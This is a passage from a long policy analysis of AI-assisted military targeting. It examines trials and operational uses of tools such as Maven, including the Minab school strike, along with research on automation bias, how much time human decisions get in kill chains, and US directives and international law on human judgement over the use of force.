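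Connecting the programs was an achievement, given that other units have struggled with incompatible systems. But errors can accumulate along such a chain. If each program were right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right only 73% of the time. Even if each were right 97% of the time, all three would be right 91% of the time.

The main result came from one participant, Captain Adam Sochia, who said that with the software his team could complete five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour it had needed for one a week earlier. This figure is more useful than the 400-fold speed of DASH 2 because it describes people and software working together. It is also close to the sevenfold gain in DASH 1. People still have to read the options and choose, so the whole job speeds up much less than the calculation does. Sochia's team had also had a week of practice by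 then.

In the official account, *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*, Henley reports that the number and quality of plans rose in the second week but gives no accuracy figures. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis of the data was still under way. He also pointed out that an Air Force battle manager lacks the authority to order a space or cyber attack and can only prepare options for a commander who has it. Sochia's comparison does not include the time that commander would need.

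All four trials were short, and the developers worked beside the users and corrected the software during the trials. In MASH the users also served as its evaluators. The Air Force, which wants to buy such tools, released the results, and no independent tester has published a check of them. But the two-week limit may have made the software look worse. General Claude said there was no time to build in all the checks, and that a version for real operations would take longer to write.

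### Twenty people and a thousand decisions

The Pentagon uses the Maven Smart System in operations. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how users attack a target with it. Image-recognition software marks a possible target with a yellow box. The user selects the target, and Maven ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, using factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can then order the attack from the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work used to require eight or nine systems, with people moving data between them.

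Two figures are often used to show what Maven can do: 20 people matching the work of 2,000, and 1,000 recommendations an hour. Both come from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Probasco's team interviewed people involved with Maven in 2023 and early 2024 and watched one of the XVIII Airborne Corps' Scarlet Dragon exercises.

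Probasco writes that the corps, with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The earlier cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members", who may not all have worked in it. If some supported it from elsewhere, a fair comparison would also count the people who supported the corps, such as the engineers from at least 21 companies who helped to develop Maven.

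Probasco also does not say whether "performance" meant speed, number of targets or accuracy. The 2003 cell was fighting a war, while the corps was in an exercise, where units sometimes fired live rounds at practice targets. The claim is good evidence that Maven saves a great deal of labour, but not that it saves 99%. In these exercises the software highlighted possible targets and passed requests along, the chain of command approved them, and the units fired.

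Probasco reports that Army leaders "hope" firing units will use Maven to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to reject targets. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* quotes a description of that rate as the "ultimate goal". The figure counts decisions soldiers make with the software's help, so it does not measure how many recommendations Maven produces.

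The goal of a thousand decisions an hour is also far beyond what the corps has reported doing. It would amount to 24,000 decisions a day, compared with the 55 targets a day that the corps described to GAO. The military technology site C4ISRNET reports a first-hand claim by Major General Cogbill that a single "target pass" now takes less than a minute. A unit that took a full minute over each target, one after another, would handle 60 an hour.

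### Three minutes in Morocco

In May 2026 American forces used Maven in African Lion, an exercise in Morocco with 30 partner nations. Dozens of people worked in an operations centre in Agadir, hundreds of miles from the mock battlefield. Lieutenant Colonel Ramon Leonguerrero told CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026) that one decision there took three minutes, and that it might have taken two or three hours five years earlier.

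That would make the process 40 to 60 times as fast. But the longer time is an officer's estimate of how long an older process might have taken, and nobody ran that process for comparison. CBS does not say when the three minutes began, or whether they included the time the guns needed to fire. Maven helped the staff reach the decision, a person approved the target and ordered the attack, and an artillery unit carried it out. Leonguerrero added that there are already systems that can decide when to fire without a person, but he would not say whether anyone had used them in a real operation.

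A gain of this size is plausible if the old process consisted mostly of collecting information. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first led Project Maven, said analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Taken literally, those figures mean that software that gathered all the data instantly would make the work 33 times as fast without speeding up the analysis. The three minutes may therefore have little to do with how Maven chose the weapon.

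### A thousand targets in a day

The United States began an air and missile campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, on 28 February 2026. Manson (2026), in *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*, reported that American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, put the total at more than 5,500 in a video released on 11 March. He said AI tools could turn work that used to take "hours and sometimes even days into seconds", according to DefenseScoop.

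Cooper was describing how the tools sift through data. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), an Arms Control Association article, gives the clearest statement that software took part in pairing. It reports senior officials as saying that the Pentagon relied on Maven both to identify the most important targets and to help choose the weapons for attacking them. In the video, Cooper also said that humans "will always make final decisions" about what to shoot and when. *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*, in The Morung Express, reports that he repeated the point at a briefing on 16 April, saying that people were "always in the loop". By these accounts, software made recommendations and people approved them before ships and aircraft fired.

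CSIS gives Maven too much credit when it calls the 1,000 strikes a tenfold increase over what was possible before the software. The number of strikes in a day also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are in range and how many targets planners have prepared. After the first day, strikes fell to an average of just over 400 a day, although the forces still had Maven. Planners probably had a long list of targets ready for the opening attack.

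Some reports also confuse strikes with recommendations. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says that Claude, an Anthropic language model that was part of Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. If that number and the number of strikes are both right, people may have accepted almost every suggestion. Journalists may instead have mistaken the number of strikes for the number of suggestions. The Pentagon has not published how many recommendations Maven made, how many of them people rejected, or how many were wrong. Even if 99% of the targets had been correct, 1,000 strikes would have included ten mistakes.

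### The school in Minab

On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles mistakenly hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. According to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg story carried by The Straits Times, investigators found that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and too much reliance on AI had contributed to the attack. These findings reached the press through anonymous officials, and the Pentagon has not released its investigation for outsiders to examine.

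The error began long before the war. The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian military compound, and the main American targeting database still listed it as a military site. Satellite images taken over several years showed a wall, separate entrances and a playground. An analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026). According to the article, no available reporting shows an AI system deciding on the attack by itself.

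Maven reportedly played a part later. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, another summary of Bloomberg's reporting, says that before the war staff used Maven to do in minutes much of the work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier conflicts. Some people at Central Command expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not flag the school. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that assess the risk to civilians, and none of their members had reviewed the site.

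Palantir, which builds Maven, denies that its software was at fault, saying it was "not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* had earlier reported that officials thought, during the preliminary inquiry, that the mistake was probably a human error and unlikely to have come from new technology.

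These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The outdated record would also have misled people working by hand, and the analyst's note had gone unread for more than six years. The later findings concern why nobody caught the error in time. A slower review might have caught it, since satellite images showed signs of a school, but there is not enough public evidence to be sure.

None of the reports criticises the choice of weapon. The missiles hit the building that the planners had listed. Software that ranks weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike cannot detect that a target is a school, because the target's identity is one of its inputs. A trial that scores only the pairing would therefore count a technically sound pairing as a success even if the strike killed the wrong people.

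On 9 March, nine days after the attack and before the investigation was complete, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a "program of record", which gives it a more permanent place in the budget. Palantir later added functions that recheck the intelligence behind a target for signs that it should not be on the list. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already found some anomalies.

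A UN-backed fact-finding mission has found reasonable grounds to believe the attack was a war crime. As Hindustan Times describes it, that finding concerns the attack, not the software. The Pentagon's independent investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April, according to a CNN story carried by the television station KEYT, and an official blamed the later delay on failures going back years. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reported that the head of Central Command told lawmakers on 19 May that the investigation was "coming to an end". In October a Pentagon official said it was still going on.

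## Which human tasks are shortened or removed before a weapon fires?

Where the equipment connects, networks and software have removed most of the human work of passing data from a sensor to a shooter, and have shortened the work of identifying targets and choosing weapons. A person usually still authorises the attack, either target by target or by switching on a rule in advance. But much of the judgement behind that approval now comes earlier, when people set target values, error thresholds and automatic rules.

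### Five tasks

Software can advise a person, decide unless a person stops it, or decide alone. The table sorts five tasks into these categories, first for a warship defending itself against missiles and then for a headquarters that plans strikes with Maven.

| Task | Warship's air defence | Planned strike with Maven | Where judgement has moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the track | Software decides alone | Software decides alone which objects to mark | Gates and false-alarm limits |
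| Identifying the target | Software advises or applies a preset rule | Software advises | Thresholds, starting probabilities, target databases |
| Choosing the weapon | Software advises, or decides unless stopped | Software advises | Target values, kill probabilities |
| Authorising | A person approves, or software proceeds unless stopped | A person approves | Preset rules |
| Aborting | A person decides | A person decides | Missile design, communications |

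The first task is the most fully automated. CEC turns radar measurements into tracks without an operator approving each match between a detection and an aircraft. Engineers set the rules for those matches in advance, when they decided how wide to make the gates and how many false tracks to tolerate. An operator can still question a track, but has little reason to when it appears as a single fused symbol.

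When software estimates the chance that something is hostile, somebody has to decide how high that chance must be before forces may attack. Israel used one such system, Lavender, to search intelligence data for suspected combatants in Gaza. It identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the campaign, and operators reportedly approved some of them in as little as 20 seconds, according to a passage from a study of Israeli personnel that a reader posted under Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think the reports of such hasty reviews were probably wrong and that the way Israel used Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. If so, the most important human decision was setting a threshold for the whole list of 37,000, where each extra percentage point of error means 370 more mistakes.

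Software is also taking over some skilled work at the weapon. The operator of a Navy laser has had to work out a drone's type and orientation from the screen to find the right point to burn. Siegel, writing for the defence site Warrior Maven, describes an effort to train software to do this using 100,000 synthetic images and 77,077 pictures of a miniature Reaper drone. The operator would no longer have to do the slowest part of the job but could still decide whether to fire.

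Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* calls Maven's tool for choosing a weapon the AI Asset Tasking Recommender. The tool only recommends a weapon, and an officer approves its pairing with a target. But the best choice depends on the target's value, and the officer may not know who entered that value or why.

A ship's crew can authorise an attack in advance by activating a rule called a doctrine statement. The crew still makes a decision, but about objects that nobody has yet seen. The officer who activates the rule has to imagine everything that might meet its conditions, including a damaged friendly aircraft flying home low and fast.

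Aborting an attack gets the least attention. Johnson and colleagues list 28 kill-chain functions, which include ordering a second attack but not calling off the first. A ship can cut off a Standard Missile-2's guidance by turning off the illuminator. The SM-6 does not need an illuminator, so stopping it depends on a command reaching the missile.

### Forty-two seconds or seven minutes

Suppose a ship has to stop an incoming missile at least 10 km away, using an interceptor that flies at 1,000 m/s. The interceptor needs 10 seconds to cover that distance, which leaves:

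time to decide = (distance at first detection − 10 km) ÷ missile speed − 10 seconds

A sea-skimming missile that crosses the ship's horizon at about 26 km, flying at 300 m/s, leaves the crew about 42 seconds to respond. If another unit supplies a fire-control-quality track when the missile is still 150 km away, the crew has over seven minutes.

| Missile's speed | Ship's own radar, about 26 km | Remote track, 150 km |
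|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 42 seconds | 7 minutes 37 seconds |
| 900 m/s | 7 seconds | 2 minutes 26 seconds |

Every step before launch has to fit into these times. If the equipment needs 10 of the 42 seconds to prepare a shot, people have 32 seconds to identify the target, agree on a weapon and approve the launch.

The number of missiles matters as much as their speed. If 12 of the slower missiles arrive together and one officer has to approve every interception, that officer has 3.5 seconds per missile with the ship's own radar and 38 seconds with the remote track. If four ships take three missiles each, each ship's officer has 14 seconds per missile even without the remote track.

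Networking can therefore give people more time, but commanders may prefer to use it for extra shots. An interceptor launched as soon as the 150 km track appeared would meet the slower missile about 115 km out, if it had the range. Every minute of deliberation would bring that meeting point about 14 km closer to the ship and leave less time for a second attempt. A commander who sets the system to fire as early as possible gives up the crew's seven minutes for a better chance of stopping the missile.

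Waiting can also improve identification, because an object's later movements help show what it is. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile. A 2004 British defence ministry inquiry said the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. It concluded that if they had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

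### Seventy-two seconds each

A ship under attack can't choose how many targets it faces, but a headquarters planning strikes largely can. If a cell of 20 people met the Army's hope, reported by Probasco, of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, each decision would get at most 72 seconds of one person's time:

20 people × 3,600 seconds ÷ 1,000 decisions = 72 seconds

That assumes all 20 review targets without a break and nobody checks their work. If two people must examine each target, each person has 36 seconds per target. If only two of the 20 have the authority to approve a strike, each approval gets about seven seconds. Software can replace many of the staff who move data, but it does not add officers with that authority.

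Probasco's figure includes decisions to reject a target, and the load would be lighter if many of those were easy. If staff dismissed 800 targets in 30 seconds each, they would have four minutes for each of the other 200. That is enough to look at an image and read a short report, but probably not to compare several years of satellite pictures.

Choosing among weapons creates a different kind of work. One program produced 6,000 solutions in an hour of DASH 2, about 300 for each problem. At ten seconds each, one person would need almost 17 hours to read them, so staff have to rely on a ranking. Colonel Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the software could rank solutions by the commander's intent and the changing situation. Someone must first express that intent in a form the software can use, and a mistake there affects every ranking.

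An article in War on the Rocks (2026) describes the danger of a "triage trap", in which a machine filters out options before the commander sees them. If the screen shows the top five of 300 options, even a sceptical officer can only reject those five or ask for more. This differs from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, because a commander affected by that bias can still see other options. The article attributes the trap more to institutions than to software, because commanders decide whether to reward their staff for speed or for careful thought.

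### Do people trust the machine too much?

Recent experiments with military participants give little support to the assumption, made by many legal and ethical scholars, that officers under pressure will approve whatever the software recommends. None of these experiments is conclusive.

The newest study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), appeared in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July. Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross of the University of Haifa and Ryan Shandler of Georgia Tech built a replica of an AI system used for military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. The difference was greatest when the strike would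 cause heavy collateral damage. Giving participants more detailed information eliminated the difference.

This is evidence of algorithm aversion, or reluctance to accept a machine's advice. The sample was large and the participants came from a force that uses such systems. But the study compared two sources of advice, and people can trust a machine less than a human analyst and still trust it too much. The approval rates also do not show whether participants rejected the right strikes. People who know researchers are studying their judgement may take more care than they would during a long night shift.

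Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested how people respond to correct and incorrect advice. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, each judged whether ten aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They had seven or ten seconds for each aircraft and could compare wing taper, wing-tip shape and tail shape. In most trials they then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

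In the easier trials with advice from the algorithm, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. These percentages include trials in which the advice was correct. For wrong advice alone, the rates adjusted for differences between the groups were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public. The cadets also got 77% correct in practice rounds, compared with 52% for the public, which is barely better than guessing. The gap in switching to wrong answers remained after the researchers adjusted for this difference in skill, but they could not show that military training had caused it.

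The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice from the algorithm about 45% of the time. That figure is probably misleading, because it seems to include trials in which the algorithm agreed with the cadet's first answer. Cadets who had no reason to switch would then have counted as rejecting the advice. If 236 cadets did five easy trials each and 44% of the trials had an algorithm's advice, there were about 519 trials with such advice, whether or not it matched the cadet's first answer, and the paper's total is 516. The result on wrong advice does not have this problem, since it counts only people who changed their answer.

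The cadets paid more attention to testing than to whether the adviser was human. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested as when told it was still in testing. That is sensible if the description is accurate, but an exaggerated claim about testing could mislead them.

The advice in this experiment was randomly right or wrong, whereas real software should be wrong much less often. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Reviewers are therefore likely to be least alert with the best software. The experiment also measured only the automation bias of acting on wrong advice. It could not detect the other kind, failing to act because the machine gave no warning, which is closer to what happened at Minab, where Maven did not flag the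 school.

Older research suggests that automation bias depends heavily on the task and the participants. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and an incentive to finish quickly. The evidence for bias was much weaker or absent where experts did work that resembled their own jobs. This is reassuring about expert analysts who have time to think, but a reviewer with 72 seconds per target has an incentive to finish quickly, as the online workers did.

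In 2024 Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues at the University of New South Wales in Canberra had participants decide whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with or without software that labelled the objects on the screen. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* reports that the labels made no significant difference in simple scenes where people trusted their own eyes. An officer looking at a symbol for an object beyond the horizon cannot rely on eyesight.

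The comparison group for the cadets came from a larger experiment by Horowitz and Kahn (2024), which had 9,000 participants in nine countries. People who knew least about AI were the most averse to it, those who knew a little tended to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew more. A short introductory course could therefore make some operators more vulnerable to automation bias.

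### Overload or rubber stamp

The best case for automation is an attack too large for people to handle. If approving each interception takes 15 seconds, an officer with 42 seconds can approve only two, and ten of 12 missiles would get through to the ship's last defences. The attacker controls how quickly the missiles arrive, so insisting on separate approvals would endanger the crew for the sake of procedure.

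People make mistakes under that kind of pressure even when the machine has the right information. Kahn and colleagues say that Aegis correctly identified the airliner that USS *Vincennes* shot down, but the crew rejected its output. Poor design may have contributed as much as the crew's distrust of the system, because the ship's large displays left out altitude.

Supporters of automation want to relieve headquarters staff of routine work. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes the ideal, in which software handles the technical detail and people spend more time on larger questions, such as whether an attack is lawful. CSET, the Georgetown centre that published Probasco's report, argues that software could make the 72-hour cycle for planning daily air missions faster and more flexible, with fewer staff and no loss of human judgement.

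Critics reply that headquarters may use the time saved to attack more targets. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* warns that when recommendations arrive faster than people can question them, human judgement risks becoming procedural. An officer would still approve each recommendation, but the approval would no longer show that anyone had considered the target.

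Approval can also become a way to avoid blame. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, points out that a commander who follows personal judgement and is wrong may look reckless, while one who follows the software can say that it was the most advanced tool available. Responsibility also spreads among the people who maintained the database, set the threshold, wrote the ranking program and approved the strike, each of whom may have done their part correctly.

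Shereshevsky considers speed a greater danger than automation bias, even if every target is lawful. The laws of war permit attacks on lawful targets but do not require them, and armies have often held back partly because they could not find or strike everything. As an illustration, he compares a human-led process that finds 100 targets a year with an AI system that produces 50 a day, more than 180 times as many. When targets can be found that quickly, planners may no longer have to choose which ones are worth attacking. He presents this as a theoretical argument, and it is unclear whether armies without such software would have shown more restraint in recent wars.

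The two sides are mostly describing different weapons. The case for automation is strong for missile defence, where delay can kill the crew and the possible targets are few and distinctive. It is much weaker for a building that has stood in the same place for years, such as the Minab school, because planners had no need to approve the strike within a minute. Mobile missile launchers fall in between, because they may drive away during a long review but can be hard to tell from ordinary trucks.

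### Showing sources and disagreement

One remedy is to show the officer which sensors and reports support a recommendation and which contradict it. The Israeli experiments partly support this because more detail made participants less reluctant to act on the software's advice. But more trust helps only when the advice is right. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or take too much effort to understand. The designs that worked best made people check the answer themselves.

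Checking three sources at 20 seconds each would take 60 of the 72 seconds. A display could save some of that time by showing the age of a target's record next to its name and prominently warning when sources disagree. At Minab, an old date might have prompted someone to look again, but no display could have shown the analyst's note while it was in a separate system.

### Limiting the rate

A headquarters can also limit how many targets its staff approve in an hour, based on how long a proper check takes. If each check takes ten minutes, 20 reviewers can handle 120 targets an hour. If only five of them are qualified to approve strikes, and each approval also takes ten minutes, the limit falls to 30.

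Nobody has published a reliable figure for how long a proper check takes, but a headquarters could measure it during exercises. Organisers could plant wrong recommendations, such as a clinic listed as a barracks, and count how many the reviewers catch at different speeds. If they caught nine in ten at 30 targets an hour and only half at 120, the commander would know how many more errors get through at the faster pace.

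A rate limit would not work for missile defence, where the attacker decides how many targets arrive. In planned strikes, it would make targets wait in a queue. Those that wait too long may move, and the software's ranking would determine which ones people see first. Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany suggest instead restricting the kinds of attack that can rely on such software. These strikes could be presumed unlawful above a fixed level of civilian harm, or lawful only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky acknowledges that "high-value" is hard to define, and that an opponent might respond by placing more of its forces among civilians.

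### Approving a group at once

In batch approval, one decision covers every object that meets certain conditions. It suits missile defence, where separate approvals take too long, but the conditions have to be narrow. A rule might cover anything that flies toward the ship below 50 m and faster than 250 m/s, within a marked zone, for the next 30 minutes.

Suppose one in 10,000 objects that meet the conditions for a sea-skimming missile is harmless. Applying the rule to 100 objects would then produce an average of 0.01 mistakes. A rule for trucks near a suspected launch site might be wrong one time in 20, or an average of five times in 100. The real rates would depend on the place and the day, but this difference explains why batch approval can be reasonable for sea-skimming missiles and reckless for vehicles on a road.

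The Tornado case shows the danger of setting the conditions too loosely. The British inquiry found that Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radar missiles were very broad, because they covered many types of missile from around the world. A bad rule leads to the same mistake with every object that meets its criteria, whereas a tired officer's mistakes vary. Rules should therefore expire automatically, and crews should have to review them whenever friendly aircraft or civilian traffic enters the zone.

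### Authority to abort

The last safeguard is letting someone call off an attack after launch. This is of little use in the ship's case, because the interceptor flies for only ten seconds and the crew would have to notice the error, agree on it and send the command almost at once. It is much more useful with an anti-ship missile that flies 500 nautical miles, because people would have most of an hour to act.

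The person who can abort also needs information that the approving officer lacked, such as a new image or a report from another sensor. Otherwise both will look at the same fused track and probably reach the same conclusion. People may also hesitate to override a machine because they trust its facts more than their own, according to Siegel's summary of an argument by Eric Jensen, a former special counsel at the Pentagon. Jensen also asks when a person should answer for an intervention that turns out to be wrong.

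Abort authority will have little effect unless the service protects people who use it in good faith. If an officer stops an interceptor and the ship is hit, everyone will know who made the decision, whereas an officer who lets a mistaken attack continue can blame the software and everyone who approved the attack earlier. The service also has to decide beforehand what a weapon does if it loses contact. An interceptor protecting a ship should probably continue, while a long-range missile approaching a busy shipping lane should probably break off.

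## What do law and policy require of the human decision?

No general American law or public Pentagon policy requires a person to approve each conventional attack before a weapon fires. Pentagon policy requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the law of war requires those who plan or decide on an attack to check the target as far as they feasibly can. These rules are hardest to apply when the sensor, fusion software, pairing software and launcher are separate products, because no single product might count as an autonomous weapon even if the combined system behaves like one.

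### Directive 3000.09

The main policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. This includes systems with a human on the loop, where an operator can override the weapon. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may find, track and identify possible targets and time the shot, as long as the operator controls the selection.

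Both kinds of system must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) and the Arms Control Association both objected that the new version, like the old one, doesn't explain "appropriate". American officials have defended this flexibility in UN talks, saying the right amount of judgment differs between weapons and even between functions of the same weapon. The flexibility is reasonable for a rule that has to cover both a ship 86 seconds from being hit and a planner studying a building for weeks, but it also makes a breach hard to prove.

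The directive is more specific about engineering. Developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions against an adaptive adversary. The weapon must finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or prompt the operator for more input. Its controls must show which actions the operator performs and which the system performs.

An autonomous weapon system also needs approval from three senior officials before formal development: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It needs approval again before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. A substantial change to its algorithms, missions or targets requires a new review. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official explaining the policy, told reporters that the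 directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review, including semi-autonomous systems and operator-supervised systems that target objects such as missiles to defend bases or crewed ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks. Aegis in its automatic mode fits the second category. The 2012 exemption covered static and onboard defence, and the 2023 version added "networked defense". A ship that shoots down a missile using another unit's radar data would therefore probably be exempt, although the exemption is for "local" defence and it is hard to call an interception 115 km away local.

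The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, for an urgent military need. The fiscal 2026 defense authorization act requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of such waivers.

### When no single part is an autonomous weapon

Suppose a satellite detects a ship, fusion software identifies it as hostile, a pairing program chooses a missile battery and sends the order, and the launcher fires. The directive excludes the satellite because it is an unarmed platform. It also excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", and the companies that wrote the two programs could claim that exclusion. The missile on its own is semi-autonomous because its developer designed it to attack whatever target an operator chose, but no operator chose the target in this chain.

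The best argument that the directive covers the chain is that it defines an autonomous weapon system by what the system does, and the chain selects and engages targets. The US military's dictionary defines a weapon system as a weapon and all the related equipment it needs to work, which could include the software that gives it targets. The directive also requires senior review when a modification makes a non-autonomous weapon autonomous. Connecting an ordinary launcher to software that selects its targets is arguably such a modification.

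The argument against treating the whole chain as a weapon system rests on the exclusions and on how the Pentagon buys equipment. Officials review a weapon before formal development and again before fielding, but a chain that a headquarters assembles during a campaign may go through neither stage and may have no programme manager to submit it for review. JADC2 is a concept, not an acquisition programme. If all software that influences a shot were part of a weapon system, the review could extend to weather forecasts and fuel records.

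CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, accepts parts of both arguments. It agrees that the definition is functional but says people still apply it to the drone or missile, not to the software that commands it. Bondar and Mande want the Pentagon to expand the definition to any software agent that can select and engage targets without an operator. They also urge the United States to experiment with autonomy now because Russia is already learning from its use in Ukraine. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan 2026) argues for a more modest update.

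The dispute matters for only one of the three chains in this table.

| What the chain does | Senior review if the whole chain is one weapon system | Senior review if only the missile and launcher count |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends a target, which an officer approves | No | No |
| Defends a crewed ship against missiles unless the crew stops it | No | No |
| Attacks ships or vehicles unless a person stops it | Yes | No |

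The directive's wording favours the middle column, since a launcher that fires at targets chosen by software no longer does what made it semi-autonomous. As officials describe them, today's strike chains belong in the first row, with a person approving each target. Moving one to the third row might take only a change of software settings. The procedure is weak because it relies on someone recognising that change as a modification and reporting it.

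### Does a new connection make a new weapon?

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

An assembled chain fits more easily under Article 36 than under the Pentagon's directive because the article covers any new "means or method" of warfare. Software that chooses targets changes how a force fights, even if the missile stays the same. Article 36 also applies to what a state adopts, which can include an arrangement that nobody bought as a single product. In its 2006 guide to these reviews, the International Committee of the Red Cross recommends a new review when a modification alters a weapon's function.

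A government could reply that nothing in the chain is new. Its lawyers have already reviewed the missile, and commanders have always used information from other units to aim weapons. Reviewing every combination would also be impractical. In the nine-node kill web described earlier, adding one shooter creates six more chains, and a headquarters under attack can't wait for lawyers to review each one.

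That objection applies to reviewing each route separately, but not to reviewing a type of chain in advance. Lawyers could approve any sensor that meets a stated accuracy for use with a particular missile, against specified kinds of target and within a specified area. NIFC-CA's engineers did something similar when they designed Aegis to require a certain track quality, regardless of which radar supplied the track. A target's identity is harder to cover this way because it has no comparable measure.

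The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, so Article 36 does not bind the country as treaty law. Lawyers disagree about whether customary law, which binds states through their general practice, also requires weapons reviews. Pentagon policy has required them since 1974, three years before the protocol.

In a September 2026 memorandum on counter-drone weapons, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told lawyers to finish such reviews generally within ten days of receiving the necessary information. Equipment that is not a weapon, such as a passive sensor, will not face extensive review, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Lighter review suits a sensor that only warns a crew, but a sensor whose reports lead directly to a shot plays a larger part in the attack.

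The memorandum also stops the services from repeating a safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk, according to the official announcement reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Reviewers could treat a new connection between two approved products as such a change.

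### Distinction and precaution

The duty of distinction requires forces to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions places the duty of precaution on those who "plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that limit harm to civilians, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

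Both duties apply to assembled chains because the duties concern the attack, not the equipment. They cover an attack that uses four separate products even if no one has reviewed or named the combination.

It is hard to identify the person who must carry out the duty. An engineer may have set the identification threshold a year earlier, and an analyst may have entered the target in a database. An officer may then have switched on a rule without knowing about either step. The engineer and the analyst did not plan this attack, and the officer may be unable to check their work. One could therefore argue that the duties no longer suit this process, because nobody both makes the decision and knows the facts behind it.

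That argument is too lenient on the officer, who chose to rely on the chain. The Pentagon's law of war manual places these duties on people, not on weapons. If a commander doesn't know how often the software mistakes a bus for a launcher, a feasible precaution may be to have someone look at each target or to leave the automatic mode off. A headquarters that assembles a chain mid-campaign will have the least test data and so the strongest reason for such a check.

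How much checking is feasible depends on the time and information available, so the law requires far more from staff planning a strike on a building than from a crew facing a sea-skimming missile. A fast network can increase the checking required of a commander, because it is harder to claim that checking was impractical when the pictures were available within a minute.

The law also judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time, not on what investigators later discover. Any chain of systems that share only some of their data raises the question of whether a note left in a separate system, like the Minab analyst's, is "available" to the people approving a strike.

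The protocol also requires attackers to presume, if in doubt, that a school is not in military use. In 2023 the Pentagon added a related presumption to its manual, requiring commanders to treat people and objects as protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Such presumptions give little protection if an outdated record leaves commanders with no doubt that a target is military.

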